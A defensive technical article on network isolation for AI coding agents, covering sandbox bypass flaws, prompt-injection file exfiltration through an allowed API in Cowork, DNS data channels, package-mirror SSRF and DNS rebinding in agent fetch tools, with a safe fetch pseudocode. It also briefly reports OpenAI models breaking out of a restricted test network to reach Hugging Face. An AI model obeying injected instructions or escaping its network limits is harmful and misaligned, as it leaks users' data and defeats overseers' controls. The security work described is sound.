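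The filter should refuse requests with malformed names rather than repair them. A name with an empty label in the middle, a control character or a label longer than the 63 characters that DNS allows has no legitimate use in a package download. If the filter repairs such a name, it may end up with a different name from the one used by the software that makes the connection. For the same reason, the proxy should connect using the converted name that it checked, not the original text the program sent.

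### Two flaws in Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Anthropic has fixed two flaws in its runtime that let commands bypass the hostname filter. One was in how the runtime handled the allowlist, and the other was in how it handled hostnames.

The first, CVE-2025-66479, affected policies with no allowed domains. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the runtime did not properly enforce its network restrictions under these policies, so sandboxed code could make outside requests, even though a developer might reasonably expect an empty allowlist to block everything. This kind of bug often occurs when a program treats an empty list the same as a missing one.

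Version 0.0.16 of the runtime fixed the flaw, which GitHub user bendrucker had reported. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes it as a protection mechanism failure and gives it a low severity score of 1.8 out of 10. The score may be low because an attacker first needs code running in the sandbox. That is weak reassurance for a coding agent, since the sandbox exists to contain such code. A test that starts the sandbox with an empty allowlist and confirms that a connection to a public website fails would catch a recurrence.

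SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the second flaw affected SOCKS requests. The filter approved a malformed hostname because its ending matched a permitted wildcard, but the operating system read only the first part of the name and connected to a different host. Hostile code in the sandbox could therefore send data to a server that the developer had never allowed. Rejecting malformed names before comparing them with the wildcard prevents this kind of flaw.

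Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw, says it was present from the sandbox's release on 20 October 2025 until version 2.1.90 of Claude Code in April 2026. He complains that Anthropic fixed it without assigning a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability, or mentioning it in the release notes. The first flaw did receive a CVE number, but only for the runtime library, which Guan points out most Claude Code users don't know exists. In his view, a team that relied on the empty allowlist had no way to learn that its sandbox had effectively been off. He also argues, in comments reported by the Russian magazine Xakep, that a broken sandbox leaves people worse informed than no sandbox, because they believe they are protected.

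Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the second flaw before Guan reported it. It said the fix appeared in the runtime's public code on 27 March 2026 and reached users in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan submitted his report on 3 April, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate.

The two accounts differ on which version contained the fix, but otherwise they mostly address different questions. Anthropic's dates, if correct, explain why it treated the report as a duplicate, but they don't answer the complaint that users received no warning. Users are unlikely to learn of a fix from a public code repository unless they follow it and recognise the change as a security fix. Someone who used an affected version with a wildcard in the allowlist would have needed a notice to know it was worth checking old logs or replacing credentials.

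Anthropic has since reported, in its review of how it contains Claude, that established components such as gVisor and seccomp were dependable and that its custom allowlist proxy was the part that failed. That failure was a separate incident in Cowork, where the proxy correctly matched an allowed hostname but the data still reached an attacker.

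## What can still pass through allowed destinations

In the Cowork incident, the files left through Anthropic's own service. Cowork needs `api.anthropic.com` to reach the model, so that hostname was on the allowlist. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other workspace files to that account, where the attacker could open them. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the discovery to Prompt Armor, a security company.

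Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to think of each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows every function it offers. For `api.anthropic.com`, that included uploading files to any customer's account. The hostname filter did not check what Claude sent or whose account received it.

A preset allowlist can include a domain that its name doesn't suggest. *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes a default network setting called "Package managers only" in Claude's code-running tool. The first domain on its list was `api.anthropic.com`.

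### Uploads to an allowed site

Code hosts, package registries and model APIs all let account holders store data, and anyone can usually open an account. The simplest defence is to leave such a site off the allowlist when commands don't need it. A harness that sandboxes only shell commands sends its model requests from outside the sandbox, so its allowlist can omit the model's API. If the whole agent runs in a container, the allowlist must include that API because the model requests come from inside the container.

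If a site has to stay on the allowlist, a proxy that decrypts traffic can restrict requests by method, path or account. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a rule for Codex's cloud tasks that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information. The rule blocks methods such as POST and PUT, which normally send or change information.

That rule works for a documentation site but blocks cloning from a code host, because Git uses POST even to clone a repository over HTTPS. To permit cloning, a developer has to add a path rule. Git fetches from one path and pushes to another, so the proxy can allow the first and block the second. Path rules can also limit the agent to one repository. They work less well with services such as GitHub's GraphQL interface, which receives reads and writes at the same path, so the proxy would have to interpret the contents of each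 request to tell them apart.

A GET request can carry data out too, because the site receives the full address of the requested page and the request's headers. Whether an attacker can read them depends on the site. Outsiders can't normally read GitHub's server logs, but many hosting companies give customers the logs for their own pages, and an attacker can be a customer. A rule that limits HTTP methods therefore protects best when the list of allowed hostnames is also short.

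Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem with an account rule. Its decrypting proxy checks session tokens and rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's service fetch something from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This placement presumably means that hostile code with administrator rights in the machine could tamper with the proxy. A credential proxy outside the sandbox can enforce a similar rule by discarding any credential a command supplies and adding the approved one.

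A hijacked agent using the developer's own GitHub token could still post a secret in a public comment, where the attacker could read it. A read-only token prevents this. Scanning outgoing requests for secrets catches some accidental leaks, but hostile code can encode a secret to avoid the scanner, and confidential source code often looks much like any other source code. Logs don't solve the problem either because, as Anthropic points out, a successful injection through a tool's output appears in the log only as an authorised API call that succeeded.

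Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to reach unapproved sites through domain fronting, in which a connection names an allowed site but the encrypted request inside is for another site on the same content delivery network. Some of these networks refuse mismatched requests, but a developer who doesn't want to rely on that needs a decrypting proxy that compares the two names.

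### Name lookups as a data channel

A command can also send data through DNS without connecting to the destination. Suppose a program looks up `build-42.example.com`. If the resolver has no stored answer, the query goes to the name server for `example.com`, where the domain's owner can read the whole name, including `build-42`. Someone who controls both the program and the domain can replace `build-42` with other data, which will have left before a firewall blocks the later connection. A name can contain only about 250 characters, so a large file would need many lookups, but an API key might need only one or two.

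Claude Code once had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-55284). Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that a prompt injection could make the agent run commands without the developer's approval and leak API keys and other secrets in DNS requests. Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025, months before it released the sandbox.

The most thorough remedy is to give the sandbox no resolver and leave name lookups to the proxy. The proxy must check the allowlist before looking up a name, as Claude Code's does. A proxy that looked up every name first, perhaps to log the address, would send out any data encoded in the name before refusing the connection.

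A wildcard weakens this remedy slightly. If the list contains `*.example.com`, a command can choose the text in front of the domain, and the proxy will look up the resulting name. The query normally goes to the owner of `example.com`, whom the developer already trusts, but some services let customers run name servers for their own subdomains. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock avoids this problem by not supporting wildcards, so a command can't influence the text of its lookups.

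Programs that can't use a proxy need a resolver they can query directly. It should answer only for names on the allowlist and refuse the rest without forwarding them. Without this restriction, even a reputable resolver will forward an attacker's query. The firewall must block every other resolver, including those that accept queries over HTTPS, because these queries look like ordinary web traffic. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a university guide based on NVIDIA's advice, also recommends limiting DNS resolution.

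The weakest option is a resolver that answers for any name but logs queries and limits their number and length. It breaks very little, but limits loose enough for ordinary work still let a short secret through. Logging is more useful alongside an allowlist, because when the resolver refuses a lookup for a long, random-looking name, the developer has a reason to investigate and the data hasn't left.

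### Package mirrors and other relays

Many companies run a package mirror, a server that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. A sandbox can then get its packages from the mirror alone, where the company can scan them and record who downloaded them. JFrog's *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* argues that coding agents bypass these checks by downloading packages directly. JFrog calls this "default behaviour", which may be an exaggeration, since the company makes the mirror software Artifactory and was announcing a product to solve the problem. An egress rule that allows only the mirror prevents the bypass regardless of the agent's settings.

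A package mirror usually has internet access itself. If a sandboxed command can make the mirror fetch any address, the command can reach the internet through it, while the sandbox's filter records only a permitted connection to the mirror. This attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), makes a program fetch an address that the requester can't reach directly. According to OpenAI (2026), its models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during an internal test that was supposed to limit their network access to a package mirror.

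The mirror therefore needs its own egress control. In its advice on a 2026 flaw in Artifactory (CVE-2026-70548), SentinelOne recommends limiting the server's outbound access to the repository hosts it requires. A firewall on a different machine should enforce this limit, so that hostile code can't remove it after taking over the mirror. The firewall should also block the mirror from reaching internal services it doesn't need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls intended to ensure that compromising one supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

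An administrator can go further by filling the mirror in advance and disconnecting it from the internet while agents use it. This removes the relay, but someone has to add each new package before an agent can install it.

The sandbox also doesn't need most of the mirror's functions. A small proxy in front of the mirror can allow package downloads and refuse requests for uploads, settings and administration. SentinelOne advises turning off the optional feature affected by the Artifactory flaw where nobody needs it.

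The agent's credential for the mirror should be read-only. With write access, hostile code could leave stolen data on the mirror for someone else to collect, or replace a package that other developers install. JFrog's *Secure AI Workflows* advises against giving an agent personal administrator credentials, or letting an agent that only searches for packages publish or delete them. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) warns that agents can use even a forgotten upload credential to share information. It advises companies to assume that agents will find and use anything they can access.

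Monitoring is easier on a mirror than on a general web proxy because a mirror's normal traffic is repetitive. An upload from a read-only client, a connection to an unfamiliar host or a sudden rise in requests should trigger an alert. Alerts on blocked requests alone would miss a relay, which uses a permitted connection. For example, when the firewall for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, blocks a request, GitHub reports it in the pull request. This shows the reviewer failed attempts but would not reveal data sent through an allowed service.

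An allowed code host can also give an agent a way to reach blocked destinations. Many projects run automated jobs when someone pushes a branch, and those jobs often have internet access. A sandboxed command that can push code may therefore be able to run it on a machine without the sandbox's network limits. Anthropic advises developers to make sure an agent cannot use its credentials on an allowed domain to trigger other network requests. For a code host, that could mean requiring a person to approve the jobs or applying the same egress limits to them.

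### Broad and narrow lists for installing packages

A narrow allowlist makes a real difference when an agent installs the packages for the unfamiliar library. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex cloud tasks had 71 entries in May 2026, covering many programming languages and Linux distributions as well as `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. The entries presumably include subdomains, since npm downloads from `registry.npmjs.org` and the list contains only `npmjs.org`.

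If all the library's dependencies come from the public npm registry, installation normally needs one host. A similar Python project needs two. The table lists the likely requirements and what else each choice permits when no rules restrict the request method or path.

| Allowed hosts | Why installation needs them | What else they permit |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | npm package descriptions and files | Publishing packages from any npm account |
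| `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` | Python package descriptions and files | Web account functions; package uploads use another host |
| `github.com` | Some dependencies and ready-built programs | Pushing code and posting comments from any GitHub account |
| An internal mirror | Every package the mirror serves | Any function the mirror leaves open to the sandbox |
| OpenAI's 71 entries | Packages for most common languages | Many upload services, and sites where strangers can publish |

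An allowlist of exact hostnames can permit downloads from PyPI while blocking uploads to it. pip downloads packages from `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, but publishers upload them to `upload.pypi.org`, which a `*.pypi.org` wildcard would also allow. npm uses the same host for downloading and publishing, so allowing only downloads requires a decrypting proxy or a mirror.

A narrow list takes work to maintain. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may involve trial and error. An npm project's lock file, which records the exact version and source of each package, is a good starting point, but it doesn't list hosts that install scripts contact. Each missing host causes a failed command or another prompt. After a failure, Claude may ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and a developer who regularly agrees gets less protection than a slightly broader list would provide. Developers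 can turn off these retries with Anthropic's `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting.

A sandbox can also allow network access for only part of the task. Codex's cloud tasks run their setup scripts with full internet access, then turn it off by default before the agent starts. This keeps the tests off the network, but a hostile install script can still connect anywhere during setup. For an unfamiliar library, it is safer to allow only one registry during installation and then cut off the network, which Sandlock can do.

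Even this policy lets hostile code in. Anyone can publish on npm, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can add malicious code to a package that many projects already use. The proxy correctly allows the download because it comes from the approved registry, so the file and network limits have to contain the code when it runs.

Pinning package versions and checking their signatures or hashes can stop an unexpected replacement. But the lock file in an unfamiliar repository comes from the same stranger as the code, so a matching hash may only show that npm downloaded what the attacker chose. A mirror can add an independent check by blocking known malicious versions and delaying new releases for a few days, though this also delays security fixes. Turning off install scripts removes one opportunity for hostile code to run, but some packages need those scripts, and the tests may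 later run code from the same package.

Anthropic notes that these traditional checks address hostile code but miss prompt injection. A package can pass all of them and still have a README with instructions for the agent.

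## Why DNS rebinding defeats an address check made before connecting

A README can also direct an agent to a web page, which the agent usually opens with the harness's fetch tool instead of a shell command. This tool often runs outside the command sandbox, as Claude Code's does, so it can connect to any address the developer's machine can reach, including internal ones.

Developers often want an agent to read documentation on any public website, which a short hostname allowlist would not permit. Many fetch tools therefore accept every hostname and refuse only internal addresses. This check is meant to prevent server-side request forgery (SSRF), whose main target on a cloud machine is the metadata service. Corgea's *DeepSeek TUI has SSRF via HTTP Redirect Bypass in fetch_url Tool* describes the usual attack, in which a prompt injection makes the model call the tool with the attacker's URL.

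A laptop has no metadata service, but it may run a development server or a database's administration page. The fetch tool only makes HTTP requests, so it probably can't do much with the database itself unless the database accepts them, as some do.

The attacker also has to get the reply. The tool returns it to the model, so the attacker needs another injected instruction that makes the agent send it on. On a shared server, the attacker may be the user who requested the page, and can read the reply directly.

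### A fetch that passes the check

Suppose the README gives the URL `http://docs.example/setup`, and the attacker owns `docs.example`. Internet standards reserve this name and the public address below for examples, and the times are illustrative.

1. **0 ms:** The model calls the fetch tool with the URL.
2. **1 ms:** The tool looks up `docs.example`. The attacker's name server returns 203.0.113.7, with a time to live of zero seconds.
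3. **20 ms:** The tool compares 203.0.113.7 with its list of internal addresses, finds no match and approves the URL.
4. **21 ms:** The tool passes the URL to an HTTP client, the software that makes the web request. The URL contains the name but not the address.
5. **22 ms:** The client needs an address, so it looks up `docs.example` again. This time the name server returns 127.0.0.1.
6. **40 ms:** The client connects to 127.0.0.1 and requests `/setup` from whatever service is listening there. The tool gives the reply to the model as the contents of the page.

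The check was right about 203.0.113.7, but the client connected to 127.0.0.1 instead, which the tool never compared with its list of internal addresses. A longer or more careful list would therefore not have prevented the connection.

An attacker who owns a domain can return any address for it, so they don't have to break into a DNS server. DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect DNS answers from forgery, doesn't help because the owner can legitimately sign every answer, as Jackson, Barth and colleagues point out in *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2009).

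HTTPS hinders rebinding because the client would expect a certificate for `docs.example`, which the service on 127.0.0.1 would not have. Rebinding therefore works mainly against services that use unencrypted HTTP, but these include cloud metadata services and many development tools.

### Why the second answer differs

If the first answer has a time to live of zero, the second lookup normally goes back to the attacker's name server, which can give a new answer.

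A cache can prevent the attack or make it easier. If both lookups use the same cache, and it keeps answers for longer than the domain owner requested, the client also gets 203.0.113.7 and the attack fails. But if the check uses an answer the harness cached a minute ago and the client starts with an empty cache, the client may get a newer address that the check never examined. Caches also make the attack unreliable, but an attacker can often try again.

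The risk is greater when one process checks the address and another makes the connection. Many fetch tools use a headless browser, which runs without a window, to load pages that depend on scripts. The browser does its own DNS lookups, keeps its own cache and may use a different resolver from the harness. An egress proxy on another machine also does its own lookups.

The address checked and the address used can differ even when nobody has changed the DNS records. A tool that checks only the first address in a DNS answer may approve a name whose second address is internal. Python's `gethostbyname`, for example, returns a single IPv4 address even if the name has others or also has an IPv6 address.

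A faster check doesn't solve the problem. A shorter gap helps in the bank account example because the rent goes out at a time unrelated to the purchase. But the owner of `docs.example` doesn't need to time a change to fall within a particular 20 milliseconds, because the name server can answer the first query with one address and the next with another, however close together they arrive.

Checking the address twice also fails, because the client still does its own lookup afterward. The tool can't safely treat two different answers as a sign of an attack, because large websites often rotate their addresses. The client has to connect to the address that the tool checked, which is called pinning.

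### The original attack on browsers

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of attack in 1996, against web browsers. A browser runs scripts from almost every page it opens, so it uses the same-origin rule to stop one site's script from reading another site's data. The rule normally lets a script read replies only from its own origin, meaning the same scheme (such as HTTP), hostname and port.

The browser's same-origin rule compares hostnames, not the addresses the browser connects to. If a hostname resolves first to the attacker's server and then to a server inside the user's company, the browser treats both as one origin, so it lets the attacker's script read the company server's replies.

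The 1996 attack used a Java applet, a small program embedded in a web page. The attacker's name server returned two addresses at once, the attacker's own and the target's, and Java let the applet connect to either. Java's developers later restricted each applet to the address it came from. In 2001, researchers described the version in the timeline above, where the name server returns one address at a time.

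Browsers responded by keeping a name's first address for a set period, whatever the DNS record's time to live. Jackson and colleagues found that this period ranged from one second in Safari 3 to 30 minutes in Internet Explorer 7. Even 30 minutes gave little protection. To keep websites available, browsers try a name's other addresses when a server stops responding, and an attacker's server can stop responding on purpose. When it did, Internet Explorer 7 moved to the next address within a second.

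When Jackson and colleagues first published their paper in 2007, browser plug-ins had created a further problem. The browser and Java each kept a separate record of which address belonged to a name, so one could hold the attacker's address and the other the target's. They called these flaws "multipin vulnerabilities". Nearly 90% of the browsers in their experiment were vulnerable to rebinding that took only a few hundred milliseconds. Users only had to view an advertisement, and Jackson and colleagues estimated that an attacker could spend less than $100 to gain control of 100,000 IP addresses, for example to send spam.

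According to the Stanford Security Lab's project page, *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks*, Sun fixed Java in October 2007 and Adobe fixed its Flash plug-in that December. Browsers no longer support either plug-in, but many of the fetch tool flaws from 2026 have the same structure, in which two components look up the same name separately. A fetch tool must also pin the address more strictly than those browsers did, without looking up the name again even if the connection fails.

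### When a web page reaches a local service

The browser form of the attack still matters for coding agents because they often run alongside small web services on the developer's machine. If the developer opens a hostile page in an ordinary browser, the page's script can exchange data with one of those services once the page's domain name resolves to the machine's own address. The model's resistance to prompt injection does not help, because the model never reads the page. The server-side form in the timeline needs no script and no visit by the developer, because the fetch tool makes the request itself.

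A local service can protect against both forms by checking the Host header, which ordinary web requests include and which contains the hostname from the URL. After rebinding, the service on 127.0.0.1 receives a request for `docs.example`, which is not one of its own names. Jackson and colleagues recommend that servers reject requests with unexpected hostnames.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and many MCP servers run on the developer's machine. Some communicate with the harness through standard input and output, so they have no network port for a web page to reach. Others listen for HTTP requests on a loopback address. If such a server doesn't require a login, a web page that uses DNS rebinding could use the server's tools, for example to read files. The MCP specification therefore requires HTTP servers to validate the Origin header,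 which the browser sets to the origin of the page that made the request.

*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in NVIDIA NemoClaw, which runs the open-source AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. NemoClaw can also run the agent's model on the developer's own hardware through a program called Ollama, so that no code or prompts go to an outside provider.

Ollama has no login. It relies on one check that rejects unfamiliar names in the Host header and another that compares the Origin header with an allowlist. The Origin check also accepts a request whose Origin and Host match, because the page and the service then appear to belong to the same site.

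NemoClaw's sandbox was a Docker container, which couldn't reach the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on all of the machine's network interfaces. Ollama skips the Host check when it listens on anything other than loopback, presumably because other machines may legitimately reach it under other names. That left the Origin check, which doesn't stop a request after rebinding because the Origin and Host headers both contain the attacker's domain and so match. A server that compared the Origin only with a fixed list would have rejected the request.

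The hostile page could then list, delete or change the models. Itach and Luz demonstrated this by adding an instruction to the template that converts each conversation into the text the model receives. A single visit to the page was enough to make the instruction persist across conversations, and OpenClaw's own standing instructions couldn't override it. The sandbox still limited what OpenClaw could do on the host, but the attack changed the model service, which ran outside the sandbox.

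NVIDIA released a fix on 25 August 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, the flaw affected Linux versions up to 0.0.25, and NVIDIA rated its severity 8.1 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) describes the flaw more broadly, as access to the model service without a login, and does not mention rebinding. That description fits because other devices on the same network could connect to Ollama directly. Developers had little reason to expect this, since NemoClaw's installer printed a message that Ollama was on "localhost". OpenCVE's entry also shows that the flaw was not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

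### The 2026 flaws in fetch tools

Developers fixed many flawed address checks in agents' fetch tools during 2026. The table groups the flaws by cause. Only some are DNS rebinding in the strict sense, where a domain's owner changes its DNS answer between the check and the connection.

| Error | Product and fixed version | Rebinding? |
|---|---|---|
| The check never looks up the name | PraisonAI's `spider_tools` (1.6.58) | No |
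| Another component looks up the name again, or chooses a different route | OpenClaw (2026.1.29, 2026.3.2 and 2026.4.10); WeKnora (0.3.0); Open WebUI (0.11.0 and 0.11.1) | Yes |
| A failed lookup counts as safe | CodeWhale (0.8.64) | Yes, combined with failing open |
| The check ignores redirects | CodeWhale (0.8.22); PraisonAI's `web_crawl` (1.6.58); Open WebUI | No, but `web_crawl` was open to rebinding as well |
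| The check ignores what a page loads | Open WebUI (0.11.0) | No |

CodeWhale is a coding agent, but most of these products are not. PraisonAI runs teams of agents, WeKnora is Tencent's system for searching documents, and Open WebUI is an interface to AI models that organisations host themselves. Their fetch tools do much the same job as a coding agent's.

### Names that the check never looks up

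According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55526*, PraisonAI's `spider_tools` did not look up ordinary hostnames before fetching a page. It detected an internal address written as a number but allowed a hostname that resolved to the same address.

This resembles rebinding because an approved name leads to an internal address, but the attacker doesn't have to change anything between the check and the connection. OSV's *praisonaiagents*, a report by the researcher Kai Aizen, notes that a permanent DNS record pointing to an internal address was enough. A comment in PraisonAI's code wrongly described the check as covering names that resolve to internal addresses, which would have reassured a developer who read it. A test with such a name would have exposed the flaw.

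The repaired check looks up the name and refuses the request if the lookup fails. This stops attacks that use a permanent DNS record, but any fetch tool that checks the address from one lookup and connects to the address from a second is still open to rebinding.

### Two lookups for one request

OpenClaw needed three fixes to ensure that it connected to the address it had checked. The first flaw, CVE-2026-6011, followed the sequence in the timeline. VulDB's *openclaw <=2026-1-26 SSRF* (2026), a report from the security company ZAST.AI, describes a gap between OpenClaw's hostname check and its web request that rebinding could exploit. OSV's *GHSA-52vj-fvrv-7q82* (2026) confirms that the web-fetch tool allowed SSRF and that version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

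The second flaw affected machines with proxy variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` set. By then OpenClaw pinned the address, but according to OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026), it could send the request through the proxy instead of the pinned connection. A proxy normally looks up the name itself, and it may have access to internal services that the agent's machine cannot reach. The advisory suggested clearing the proxy variables or turning off the web tools until developers could upgrade. Turning off the tools is safer if the proxy is also the egress filter, because clearing the variables might let a fetch tool outside the sandbox bypass the filter.

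The third flaw was in OpenClaw's browser tool. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the project's advisory, explains that the check could examine a different address from the one Chromium then used. Under a restrictive policy, the repaired version refuses any hostname not on the allowlist. This makes the tool less useful for general browsing, but the harness no longer has to predict which address Chromium will choose.

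WeKnora's flaw, CVE-2026-30858, also involved a browser. GCVE's *GHSA-H6GW-8F77-MMMP* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, explains that WeKnora checked the URL once and then passed it unchanged to a headless browser, which did its own DNS lookup. The attacker didn't need an account but, according to the advisory, might need several attempts.

It also warns that the flaw could expose credentials from the first version of Amazon's metadata service. The second version requires a token that the client must request with PUT, so a tool that sends only ordinary GET requests can't obtain the credentials. Cloud customers who have turned off the first version are therefore less exposed, but their other internal services may still be exposed.

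Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54020* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI. Open WebUI rejected names that resolved to internal addresses, but its HTTP clients looked the names up again when they connected. The flaw affected several features, including web pages, images in chats and users' profile pictures. Version 0.11.0 fixed it in the ordinary HTTP clients, but that did not fix the browser.

The optional loader that uses Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, still had the same problem. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87996* (2026), Python code checked the hostname and then the browser looked it up again. A user who had an account and controlled a domain's name server could read replies from internal services. Version 0.11.1 fixed this in September. A project that repairs one fetch path has to find every other feature that accepts a URL, including those that make the request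 through a browser or an image library.

The severity scores for these flaws are hard to compare. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-6011 rates OpenClaw's first flaw 2.9 out of 10 on the current scale, assuming an attack is difficult. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75856* (2026) rates CodeWhale's similar flaw 9.2 on the same scale, assuming an attack is easy and the effects are serious. The real risk depends on which internal services the fetch tool can reach, and a general score cannot reflect that.

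### A failed lookup that counts as safe

CodeWhale, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, pinned the address when its lookup succeeded. If the lookup failed, it had no address to check or pin. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75856* explains that CodeWhale let the request continue because it assumed the request would fail too. But the HTTP client did another lookup, which could succeed and return an internal address.

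NVD's *CVE-2026-75856* confirms this sequence, and Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-75856* reports that CodeWhale's maintainers validated the flaw and fixed it in version 0.8.64. The attack counts as rebinding because the DNS answer changes between the check and the connection, although the first answer is an error instead of a public address. The check also failed open, letting requests through when the lookup failed, and the repaired version refuses them.

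SecureLayer7's demonstration gave the attacker control of the resolver that CodeWhale used, which a remote attacker wouldn't normally have. A domain's owner can also make lookups for that domain fail, but an ordinary resolver may retry or cache the failure, so the attack would probably be less reliable. The assumption is unsafe even without an attacker, because on a busy network one lookup can fail and the next succeed.

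### Redirects and the contents of a page

A redirect is a reply that directs the client to another URL, for example when a page has moved. Most HTTP clients follow redirects automatically, so if the fetch tool checks only the first URL, an attacker's public server can redirect the client to an internal URL.

A redirect can contain the internal address, so unlike rebinding, it doesn't need a DNS answer to change. Some defences against rebinding therefore fail against redirects. A local service that checks the Host header can reject a request for `docs.example`, but after a redirect to `http://127.0.0.1/`, the header contains 127.0.0.1, which the service will probably accept. Pinning the first address also fails if the client treats the redirect as a new request and doesn't check the new destination.

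CodeWhale had this flaw before version 0.8.22. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45310*, CodeWhale's fetch tool checked the first address but followed up to five redirects without checking the others. CodeWhale therefore fixed its redirects well before it fixed the failed lookups.

PraisonAI's `web_crawl` tool was vulnerable to both DNS rebinding and redirects. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55524* (2026), it looked up the hostname once, rejected internal addresses, and then passed the URL to a client that looked up the hostname again and followed redirects without further checks. An attacker could use either method to make the tool return an internal service's reply. A separate entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-55525* (2026), covers only the redirects, and fixing those alone would have left the tool open to rebinding.

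Open WebUI's Playwright loader also followed redirects without checking them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54018* (2026). In a browser, a page can also load images, scripts and data from other addresses after it opens. OSV's *CVE-2026-70479* explains that the loader checked only the request for the main page, so a script on that page could request data from an internal address and add it to the text that Open WebUI collected. Like a redirect, this works even if the internal address never changes, so the tool has to check every request the browser makes.

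## Tying the address check to the connection

Checking every request helps only if the request goes to the address that passed the check, so the lookup, the check and the connection must form a single operation.

### Resolve, check, connect

This pseudocode fetches a page from the public web. The numbered comments match the explanations below it.

```
fetch(url, redirects_left = 5):
    target = parse(url)                                # 1
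    refuse unless target.scheme is http or https

    addresses = look_up(target.host)                   # 2
    refuse if the lookup failed or found nothing       # 3

    for each address in addresses:                     # 4
        refuse if is_internal(address)

    connection = connect(one of addresses, target.port)    # 5

    if target.scheme is https:                         # 6
        start TLS, require a certificate for target.host
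    reply = request target.path with Host: target.host

    if reply is a redirect:                            # 7
        refuse if redirects_left is 0
        return fetch(reply.location, redirects_left - 1)
    return reply
```

1. The tool splits the URL into its parts once, and every later step uses those parts instead of the original text. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023), a guide from a security testing company, describes applications that check a URL with one library and request it with another. The two libraries may find different hostnames in the same text, in which case the check examines the wrong host.
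2. The tool looks up the name once, so the domain's owner gets no second query to answer differently.
3. A failed lookup leaves nothing to check, so the tool refuses the request, as CodeWhale now does.
4. The tool tests every address in the answer, because any of them could be internal.
5. The tool pins the connection to one of the tested addresses. If that address doesn't respond, the tool can try another from the same list, but it must not look up the name again.
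6. The hostname still matters once the connection is open. A server that hosts many sites uses the Host header to choose among them, and a TLS certificate normally contains a hostname, not an address. A developer who simply replaces the name in the URL with the address will get certificate errors. Turning off certificate checks to get rid of those errors would create a worse flaw.
7. A redirect contains a new URL, so it goes through the whole function again. The HTTP client's own redirect handling has to be off, because it would skip the earlier steps.

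In the earlier timeline, `docs.example` resolved first to 203.0.113.7 and then to 127.0.0.1. With this function, the tool resolves the name only once, so it connects to 203.0.113.7 and receives whatever page the attacker serves there. If the name server answers that single query with 127.0.0.1, the tool refuses at step 4.

HTTP clients often reuse an open connection for the next request to the same host. This is safe if the function opened the connection, because a connection's address can't change while it is open.

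Every feature that accepts a URL should call the same address-checking function. According to Corgea's copy of Kai Aizen's advisory, PraisonAI's file tools already looked up names and tested each address, while its page-fetching tools used a weaker check from the same package. The advisory recommended using the stronger check everywhere and then pinning the connection.

### Internal addresses in other forms

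Step 4 depends on recognising an internal address. *Local Network Access*, a draft browser standard from the Web Incubator Community Group (WICG), lists address ranges that don't belong to the public internet. The table shows the most important ones. The number after the slash is how many leading bits the addresses share, so 127.0.0.0/8 covers every address that begins with 127.

| IPv4 | IPv6 | Use |
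|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 | Loopback |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | fc00::/7 | Private networks |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | Link-local, including the usual cloud metadata address |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | | Networks inside internet providers |
| 0.0.0.0/8 | :: | No specific machine, though some systems connect to themselves |
| | fec0::/10 | An obsolete private range |

A check that covers only IPv4 leaves IPv6 connections unchecked. The same machine often has both kinds of address, and a domain's owner can publish either.

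An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, usually written as four parts separated by dots. For 127.0.0.1, the number is $127 \times 256^3 + 1 = 2{,}130{,}706{,}433$. Some programs accept that number as a hostname in decimal, hexadecimal or octal, so a check that compares text has to handle every spelling. The function above avoids this problem by testing the binary address that the lookup returned and connecting to that same address.

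An IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address. For example, the IPv4-mapped address `::ffff:127.0.0.1` leads to the same place as 127.0.0.1. WICG's procedure extracts the IPv4 address and then tests it. Some libraries do this automatically. A reader commenting on Andrew Ayer's *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang* (agwa.name, 2019) warned that its list of ranges omitted mapped addresses. Ayer tried one and found that his code rejected it, because Go treats the two forms as equal when it compares ranges. Another language may not, so this case belongs in the tool's tests.

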